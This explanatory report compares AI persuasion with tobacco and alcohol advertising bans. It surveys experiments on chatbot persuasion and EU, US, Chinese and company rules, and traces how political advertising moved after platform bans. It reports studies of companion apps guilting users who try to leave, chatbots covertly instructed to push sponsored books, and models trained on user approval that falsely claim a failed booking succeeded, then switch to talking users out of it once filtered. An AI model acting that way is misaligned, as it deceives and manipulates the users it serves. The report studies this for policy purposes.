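Norway's experience makes it more likely than not that a near-total ban on alcohol advertising reduces drinking. It is much less certain that a ban in a single medium does, despite IARC's conclusion.

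These studies are weakest on why a partial ban might fail. Saffer and Chaloupka think limited bans have little effect because companies move their advertising to other media, but their estimates compare laws with consumption and don't track where companies spent their advertising money.

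## How do AI systems persuade, and how far does the comparison with advertising hold?

In experiments, people who spend about ten minutes discussing a political issue with a persuasive chatbot typically move around 9 points towards its side on a 100-point scale. In ordinary use the effect can be far smaller, because the subject rarely comes up. Shoppers, by contrast, ask for recommendations themselves, and giving the chatbot hidden sales instructions can greatly affect what they choose. Chatbot companies also have several ways to influence users, and can switch between them more easily than a tobacco company could move its advertising from television to magazines. But much AI persuasion is useful, so the case for a comprehensive ban is weaker than it was for tobacco advertising.

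### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues.

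| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
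| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were apparently the same size and differed only in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. The difference in post-training affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A company or campaign therefore doesn't need the largest models to persuade people.

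Personalisation had less effect than many people fear. Some models had a participant's age, gender, politics and reasons for their initial view, but no method of using this information increased persuasion by more than 1 point.

Telling the AI to use facts was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the newer GPT-4o was less accurate under these instructions, with 62 percent of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

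The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

A contest between AI and human debaters gives more direct evidence that the amount of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's views 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and the AI wrote 294. After coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind, but this gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. They changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't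 show which mattered more.

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of UK adults who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Instructing the AI to use facts was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. As with tobacco marketing, measures of attitudes can be a poor guide to how people act.

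### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a persuasive conversation. A company that wanted to influence its users' politics would have to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk being noticed. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

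Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. They built an assistant and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

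The hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by an estimated 21 percentage points with the open conversation and 1 point with the hidden persuasion, and the smaller shift was not statistically significant.

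Forty percent of participants in the hidden-instructions group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the rarity of mentions can't explain the whole difference, because adjusting for the people the arguments never reached raises the estimate to only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings weren't persuaded more.

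The tenfold difference probably overstates the gap in lasting influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation would still have had about four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

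Velez and colleagues compare the small effect of the hidden persuasion to the small effect campaign advertisements have on how much voters like a candidate. They deliberately gave the assistant restrained instructions and didn't train a model specifically to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more. But even this mild attempt made participants slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

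### Sponsored recommendations

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot what to buy has already given the company a chance to persuade them.

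For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book (percent) | Detection score (percent) |
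|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7 | 9.5 |

(The detection score is the share of books people named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

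Conversation alone made little difference until the chatbot was told to sell. It then praised the sponsored books and often described the others flatly or with caveats. Disparaging the alternatives was more strongly associated with people choosing sponsored books than praise was, but nearly all the sponsored books received praise, so there were few unpraised ones for comparison. The closest tobacco equivalent is a shopkeeper whom a manufacturer pays to recommend its brand, which may influence customers more than a sign on the counter.

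Labels seem to be a weak protection, though the evidence is unclear. The labelled and unlabelled versions come from separate studies about three weeks apart, and the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point reduction to a slight increase. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* examined a different kind of label, which told readers that AI had written the message. The AI-written messages moved views of policies by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

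People may respond more to a speaker's motives. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A "Sponsored" label also reveals a motive, but shoppers may be used to that motive.

In the book experiment, people made a single choice and weren't spending their own money. They could then give up the book for $1, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. So the chatbot changed which book people chose without making them more likely to value a book over a dollar. This resembles the tobacco industry's claim that advertising moves customers between brands without increasing total sales, though a single choice of e-book can't show whether sponsored chatbots would make people buy more over a year.

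### When users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, from 13.5 percent in Chai to 59 percent in PolyBuzz. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

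The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is designed for mental wellbeing and its owner is a public benefit corporation, so its incentives may explain the difference. But one app is little evidence. The audit also can't show that the other companies planned the manipulation. Their models might have learned to plead from fiction, or from training that rewarded long conversations.

In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies keep people chatting. After a 15-minute chat and a goodbye, people who received a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who were told the chatbot had "one more thing" to say stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who received a plea not to leave stayed 42 seconds.

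Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, so counting messages would overstate the tactics' success. In another experiment, the same tactics increased people's intention to stop using the app, so a company could prolong a conversation briefly but lose the customer later.

### Where an operator can place influence

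An operator is a company that runs an AI system or builds a product on one. Operators can influence users in ways other than advertising, and commercial products already include several of them.

| Route | What the operator can do | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisements | Show a sponsored product in the chat | Sponsored placements in ChatGPT |
| Ranking | Put a paying seller's product first | Standard practice on shopping sites |
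| System prompt | Give the model standing instructions to favour a product or view | Common for controlling a chatbot's behaviour; effective for selling in the book experiment |
| Training | Reward replies that please users or keep them talking | Some companies train on user feedback |
| Memory | Tailor replies to what a user said in earlier conversations | Common in assistants |
| Follow-up messages | Give someone who is leaving a reason to stay | Companion apps |
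| Tone | Make the chatbot sound warm, needy or confident | Companion apps |
| Price | Offer a discount, or free access paid for by advertising | ChatGPT's free tier |

A company may use one of these features to help people rather than manipulate them. For example, an assistant that remembers someone's allergies can recommend better recipes. But the company could also use the same feature for selling, without building anything new.

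Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. It launched in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, and had 20,000 advertisers by late August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, though The Information gives 83. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

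*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and an auction then determines which ad appears. An advertiser can therefore reach someone who has just explained what they need, whereas a cigarette billboard showed the same picture to every driver.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put it at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. Annualised figures scale recent revenue up to a full year, so one taken during a shopping peak may overstate the year's revenue.

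These figures show that companies are buying the ads, but not how well the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining in August about poor results. Advertisers may be buying the ads to learn about a new medium, or to avoid leaving it to their rivals.

### Does influence move inside a model?

Training can redirect how an AI system persuades without anyone choosing the new tactic, whereas a tobacco company redirects its marketing because someone decides to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide an early example in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so training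 made the model more likely to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant became more likely to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

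An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose 10 percent of users approve of an honest error message, 80 percent approve of a false confirmation, and 40 percent approve when the assistant talks them out of the trip. Training on approval favours the false confirmation. If a filter removes conversations with false confirmations, training favours talking users out of the trip instead. Approval falls from 80 to 40 percent, but manipulation still gets more approval than honesty. Similarly, a company that moves its advertising from television to magazines can lose sales and still have a reason to advertise.

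Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in some of the other settings. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data was less useful. It did little to stop a simulated therapist from encouraging harmful habits, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give it mainly to them. Someone looking only at an average across all users could easily miss this.

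These results show that training can redirect manipulation, but they come from old models and simulated users, so they don't show how often this happens in commercial systems. Newer experiments examine how much persuasive power remains when one form of persuasion is restricted.

- Salvi and colleagues told their sales chatbot to avoid being noticed. It personalised its descriptions less and gave rival books fairer treatment. Sponsored choices fell from 41 points above chance to 21, so about half of the effect survived.
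- In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with debaters, limiting the AI's message length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30 percent. The conversations didn't become longer to make up for this.
- All eight strategies in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues worked, raising signatures by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. If a law left only the weakest one, about two-thirds of the strongest one's effect would remain.

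None of these restrictions removed most of the effect, but each one tested reduced it. The petition result suggests that rhetorical techniques are close substitutes, so banning one of them, such as emotional appeals, might do little. The routes in the book experiment were much poorer substitutes. A shopping assistant that had to rely on ranking instead of persuasive descriptions would keep only about a sixth of its effect above chance. These models were not trained under the new restriction, though, and such training might recover some of the loss.

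### Where the comparison with tobacco holds

AI companies have a commercial reason to influence users, as tobacco companies did, and several ways to do it. Both make it more likely that they would respond to a partial ban by shifting to other forms of persuasion. But the profit motive also gives AI companies a reason for restraint, because an assistant that seems biased may lose users, whereas a smoker who dislikes a billboard can ignore it and keep buying cigarettes. This restraint depends on users noticing the bias, and only 22 percent of people who chatted with the openly persuasive book assistant reported any.

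An AI company can change tactics much more cheaply than tobacco companies could after 1971, when they had to buy magazine pages and billboard space. An operator can edit a system prompt in minutes. This seems to make redirection a greater concern, but if each route costs almost nothing, a company has no reason to wait for a ban before using it. A ban on advertisements in chat wouldn't free up a budget for biased recommendations, which never needed much of one.

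Users may tolerate only a certain amount of selling before they leave for a rival assistant. If so, a company that can no longer show advertisements could add more persuasion elsewhere without annoying people more than before. Tolerance would work like the fixed advertising budget in Saffer's theory, and closing one route would lead to more use of the others. This is a conjecture, but people in the voter experiment became less willing to keep using the assistant, which suggests that such a limit exists.

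Redirection is harder to see in private conversations. A researcher can count the cigarette signs in a shop, and smokers can say whether they noticed a billboard, but a chatbot can tell just one person that a book is too slow for them. Surveys of what people notice would miss much of this, since most people in the book experiment didn't realise that the chatbot was favouring certain books. So far, tailoring messages seems to do more to hide persuasion than to strengthen it, since personalisation added little in the political experiments.

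The strongest argument against copying tobacco policy is that AI persuasion is often useful. A chatbot may persuade someone to see a doctor about chest pain or to stop believing a conspiracy theory. The public loses little from a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising because tobacco is so harmful, but a comprehensive ban on AI persuasion would also remove good advice. Governments therefore can't ban all AI persuasion the way they tried to ban all cigarette advertising. They could still ban all AI persuasion that serves a particular harmful purpose, such as promoting cigarettes through a chatbot.

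AI persuasion also has no single harmful product whose sales could show whether a rule had worked. Researchers judged tobacco bans by how many people smoked. The possible harms of AI persuasion include poor purchases, false beliefs and time lost to an app, and a rule could reduce one while increasing another. This makes it harder to tell whether firms have defeated a rule's purpose by redirecting their persuasion.

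AI companies could measure the effects of persuasion far better than tobacco researchers could. They hold records of conversations and can randomly give some users a different version of the assistant, as Velez and colleagues did. A company could learn within weeks whether a new system prompt changes what people buy through its service, whereas researchers still disagree about how the 1971 broadcast ban affected smoking. The records are less useful for measuring effects on votes or on purchases made elsewhere, and outsiders usually can't see them.

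## What do current rules on AI influence target?

The EU bans manipulative AI systems only if the manipulation is likely to cause significant harm. California and New York require companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, but neither state's companion law stops a chatbot from pleading with someone who wants to leave. After Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle magazines or regional news outlets kept running a Hungarian minister's campaign videos as paid advertisements.

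Half of the ten rules below combine more than one type.

| Rule | Status | Type | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Content and effect | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 | Content | Chatbots and deepfakes that people could mistake for the real thing |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, July 2025 | Effect | Models capable of manipulation on a large scale |
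| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force; replacement proposed November 2026 | Content and effect | Listed sales tricks, and other practices that distort consumers' decisions |
| EU political advertising regulation | In force since October 2025 | Content | Labels, funding and targeting of political advertisements |
| Google's and Meta's own bans | In force since autumn 2025 | Channel | Political advertisements on their platforms in the EU |
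| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Content, in one channel | Companion chatbots |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Content, in one channel | Companion chatbots |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | In force | Effect | Practices that mislead or injure consumers |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Draft published December 2025 | Content and effect, in one channel | Chatbots that imitate human personality |

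The only pure channel rules in the table are those Google and Meta wrote for themselves. Governments first restricted tobacco advertising by channel, but for AI they have mostly tried to describe the bad behaviour.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits, starting with harmful manipulation and deception. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks this ban into four conditions, all of which a case must meet. The first is that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, so the other three largely determine which cases the ban covers.

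To be covered, the system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines don't require any human intent to deceive, despite the word "purposefully". This matters for chatbots that pick up manipulative habits in training without anyone planning it. The guidelines also accept that a visible label on a deepfake makes deception less likely.

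Next, the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. A company that aims to distort behaviour can't defend itself by saying it never checked whether the technique worked. A company without that aim can still break the law if its technique has that effect, and the effect need only be likely, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24*. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law to define material distortion.

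Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The law firm Freshfields lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

So the ban applies only when there is both a technique and at least a likely effect. Four examples show how much this leaves out. The verdicts on them are interpretations of the text, not court rulings.

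| Example | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that hides its sponsor and sells e-books | Probably | Yes | Unlikely | Probably not |
| The same chatbot selling ruinous loans | Probably | Yes | Likely | Probably |
| Subliminal messages that help people stop smoking | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| Honest companion app that a lonely user can't put down | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |

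The first example is close to the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a sales chatbot nearly tripled the share of people choosing sponsored books. That is a very large effect on behaviour, but for most people the worst result is buying a book they don't enjoy. The smoking example comes from the guidelines themselves, as does a version of the last one. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that, under the guidelines, companion systems designed to be more engaging are not expected to cause significant harm as long as they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. Under the same guidelines, advertising that uses AI to personalise content isn't inherently manipulative if it complies with the Act and with privacy, consumer and platform law.

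Article 5's ban applies to AI systems in any medium, so a company can't escape it by moving a manipulative technique from text chat to a voice assistant. It might escape the ban by using the technique only where the stakes for each user are low. The Act mentions harm to groups, so an authority might try to add up small losses across millions of people, but it would have to show that the total was significant and that the technique caused it.

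A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as their age, disability or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only when the AI distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but it doesn't require a particular technique. Freshfields gives the example of insurance pricing that uses people's circumstances to charge poorer customers more. This ban is closer than the first to a rule based only on effects, although it protects only some people.

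National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans and can fine a large company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission recommends judging each case in its context, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. That is sensible for such a broad rule, but it means a company can't be sure in advance whether a practice is banned. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

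### Disclosure and consumer law

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changes the AI Act. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. They delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the disclosure duties in Article 50 still took effect in August.

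*EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) describes duties for the providers of AI systems and the businesses that use them. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

Article 50's duties address one kind of deception, but a shopper who knows that an assistant is a machine may still not know that a publisher is paying for its recommendations. Experiments have also found that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it significantly less persuasive. The duties may be worth having for other reasons, such as preventing fraud, but they probably do little to limit influence.

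The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a different danger: persuasion or deception that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly through long conversations in which people can't tell they are being influenced. The code calls this harmful manipulation. It is one of four risks that companies must assess in their most capable models, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, and signatories set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. A model could pass this assessment and still be used in a shopping assistant that pushes people hard to buy.

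Ordinary consumer law fits the shopping assistant better. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. It also covers paid placement in search results without clear disclosure, though a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result. In addition to the blacklist, the directive has a general test for careless or dishonest practices that distort the average consumer's decisions. Unlike Article 5, neither part requires significant harm, so the e-book chatbot would be more likely to break this directive than the AI Act.

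On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the directive into a regulation, so one text would apply directly instead of 27 national versions. It would also add nearly twenty fairly specific duties. The proposal responds to a 2024 review that found existing law was becoming less effective against influencer marketing, personalisation, addictive design and "dark patterns", which are interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

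The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the Digital Fairness Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome parts of the text but leave open whether it would protect people well when they face personalised prices or use AI agents. Agents that shop for people are a problem for rules about interfaces, because the seller may only have to influence the software's choice.

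### Companion chatbots

California and New York have written rules for one kind of product, the companion chatbot. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break and repeat that it isn't human at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

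New York's law also requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and it requires that both adults and minors be reminded every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law does much about the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. A chatbot could plead with users to stay every time they say goodbye without coming near the three-hour limit. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more chatbot use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

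Both laws also exempt customer service bots. The exemption makes sense for rules about emotional dependence, but a shop's chatbot can use the same friendly manner to sell things.

China's approach is much more direct. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and communicate emotionally. The draft would forbid providers from using emotional traps or misleading information to induce unreasonable decisions, and from making addiction or psychological control a design goal. Providers of emotional companionship services would have to let users leave promptly when they ask to. The draft also proposes a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

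A regulator could check the exit rule with the kind of goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues ran. Deciding what counts as an emotional trap would be harder. Because these rules apply to human-like services, a provider might also argue that its product is just a search tool with a pleasant tone.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to nearly every consumer business and isn't specific to any technology. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The unfairness test is probably the clearest effect-based rule in American law that could apply to AI persuasion.

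The FTC has used these powers against manipulative design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. But that case also relied on a specific law about online subscriptions, so it is a poor guide to how far section 5 would reach alone.

The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from user engagement. These orders collect information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They could still be useful, because only the companies know whether a more emotional chatbot keeps people subscribed.

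### What AI companies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each treat persuasion differently. OpenAI tracked it as a category of danger in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, until April 2025. It then removed the category and said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A few months later it signed the EU code, which still requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

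OpenAI also promised in January 2026 that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. This addresses the most obvious way to redirect persuasion, which is to move it from labelled advertisements to unlabelled recommendations. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because they can't see the instructions and training behind an answer.

Anthropic's rules mainly restrict how Claude persuades people. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the assistant should behave. It allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses, and businesses that build on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate their users against those users' own interests. Anthropic also said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free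 of advertising. In 2025 it loosened its rules on politics, replacing a general ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower limits on deception and voter targeting.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. This rule targets effects, and its threshold is so high that few commercial uses would approach it.

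The companies can enforce these rules faster than a government could, because they control the models and can close accounts. They can also change the rules whenever they like. A customer who dislikes one company's rules can switch to another company or run an open model.

### Where political advertising went

The best evidence so far of redirection under these newer rules comes from political advertising in the EU. The Regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising doesn't ban such advertising. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* describes its main requirements as disclosure, record-keeping and limits on targeting. Google and Meta decided that complying was too difficult. According to PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU*, Google announced its withdrawal from EU political advertising in November 2024 and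 Meta in July 2025, before the rules applied on 10 October 2025. The content rule therefore led both companies to close their platforms to political ads, a channel ban that no legislator had voted for.

Hungary was an early test. In the first nine months of 2025, advertisers in Hungary spent about €10.6 million on political advertisements on Google and Meta, and government-affiliated advertisers accounted for 87 percent of that spending. Krekó and Molnár report in *The Houdini Ads* that most major political advertisers then disappeared from the companies' public records and the volume of political advertising fell. But some advertisements continued, often without a political label.

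| Advertiser on Meta's platforms | Period | Advertisements | Classified as political |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Movement (NEM), a pro-government group: AI-generated videos | 10 October to 15 February | 94 | 95 percent by mid-February |
| Three pages promoting the justice minister, Bence Tuzson | 9 October to 26 January | 1,257 | 4 percent |
| "Not Our War", an anonymous page | To mid-February | 129 | None; Meta removed 15, reportedly for violent images |
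| Pages affiliated with the governing party, Fidesz | 1 January to 11 February | 456 | 31 percent on 13 February, 71 percent on 16 February |

The last three rows come from Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by a civil liberties group. The minister's videos appeared on newly created pages presented as entertainment or regional news. "Not Our War" had only a few hundred followers but reached hundreds of thousands of people through paid promotion. From February, it targeted five municipalities in the minister's constituency. On TikTok, which had banned political advertising for years, a candidate reached more than 200,000 users through the account of a civil association she had founded.

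Campaigns also changed what they advertised. Fidesz built online groups such as "Fight Club", which had nearly 60,000 members. After the ban, these groups ran more than 4,000 advertisements on Meta inviting people to join or interact with them. Once someone joins, the party can reach them without buying another advertisement. Like the brewers who advertise alcohol-free beer, the party pays to promote something the rule may not cover and delivers the restricted message later.

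The ban seems to have removed far more advertising money than it redirected, judging by the spending that is visible. Government-affiliated advertisers had been spending about €1 million a month on Google and Meta. NEM spent at least €148,360 in a little over four months, or around €35,000 a month. But NEM was only one advertiser, and an advertisement without a political label doesn't trigger disclosure of its cost, so nobody can calculate the total. The ban therefore made its effects harder to measure. Google also closed its archive of past political advertisements, and it removes from its public records any advertisements it stops.

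Small sums could still buy a large audience. NEM's four most popular videos each got between 10 million and 28 million views, many of them repeat views, since the country has fewer than 10 million people. Comparable videos without paid promotion got 14,000 to 57,000. People had already seen most of NEM's advertisements by the time Meta labelled them. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Arning later counted 183 advertisements from the group, worth at least €200,000. Meta had classified 84 percent of them as political, but again often too late to limit their reach.

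Fidesz lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). It had trailed by more than 10 points in polls during the campaign, so the defeat doesn't show that the advertisements failed. They might have narrowed the gap or had no effect, but nobody has measured how many votes they changed.

Not all of the persuasion in Hungary was redirected. Pro-government groups and influencers were active before the ban, and some advertisers kept using Facebook because Meta didn't stop them. Hungary had also not designated an authority to enforce the EU regulation. As with China's tobacco rules, weak enforcement meant that advertisers had much less need to switch to other channels.

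Meta also had trouble enforcing its ban outside Hungary. Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* reports that University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 Dutch-language advertisements from early 2026 and found more than 500 by parties or local candidates. Many stayed online for almost a week, although the accounts could identify themselves as political parties. In Cyprus, researchers searched the advertising libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of parties and candidates and found election advertising on platforms that prohibit it, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation*.

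Other campaigns used channels that were still lawful. Votta's *Political Ad Spend Tracker* lists €27.3 million of Dutch political advertising declared by the end of March 2026 to a joint website for television, radio, print, outdoor and online media. This included €11.0 million for the 2025 parliamentary election and €15.3 million for the 2026 municipal elections. Votta's claim that attention has shifted back towards traditional media is plausible, but there are no matching figures from before the ban, so the tracker can't show how much of the money used to go to Facebook.

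In Denmark, the advertising technology company Adnuntius has a clearer claim to have gained the business. Its *We Delivered the Political Ads for Denmark's Election* says it delivered the "absolute majority" of digital political advertising for the 2026 general election, for parties across the political spectrum. The company is promoting its own services and doesn't say how this compared with earlier spending on Google and Meta. If the claim is right, some redirection was what the regulation's supporters should want, because the advertisements moved to a seller willing to follow the transparency rules.

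Losing a channel also affects some advertisers more than others. Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, had used Facebook to reach people interested in Arabic pop music and Turkish television dramas. Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) describes this targeting as one of the party's most powerful tools. A national television advertisement would be a poor replacement because most viewers are not potential Denk voters.

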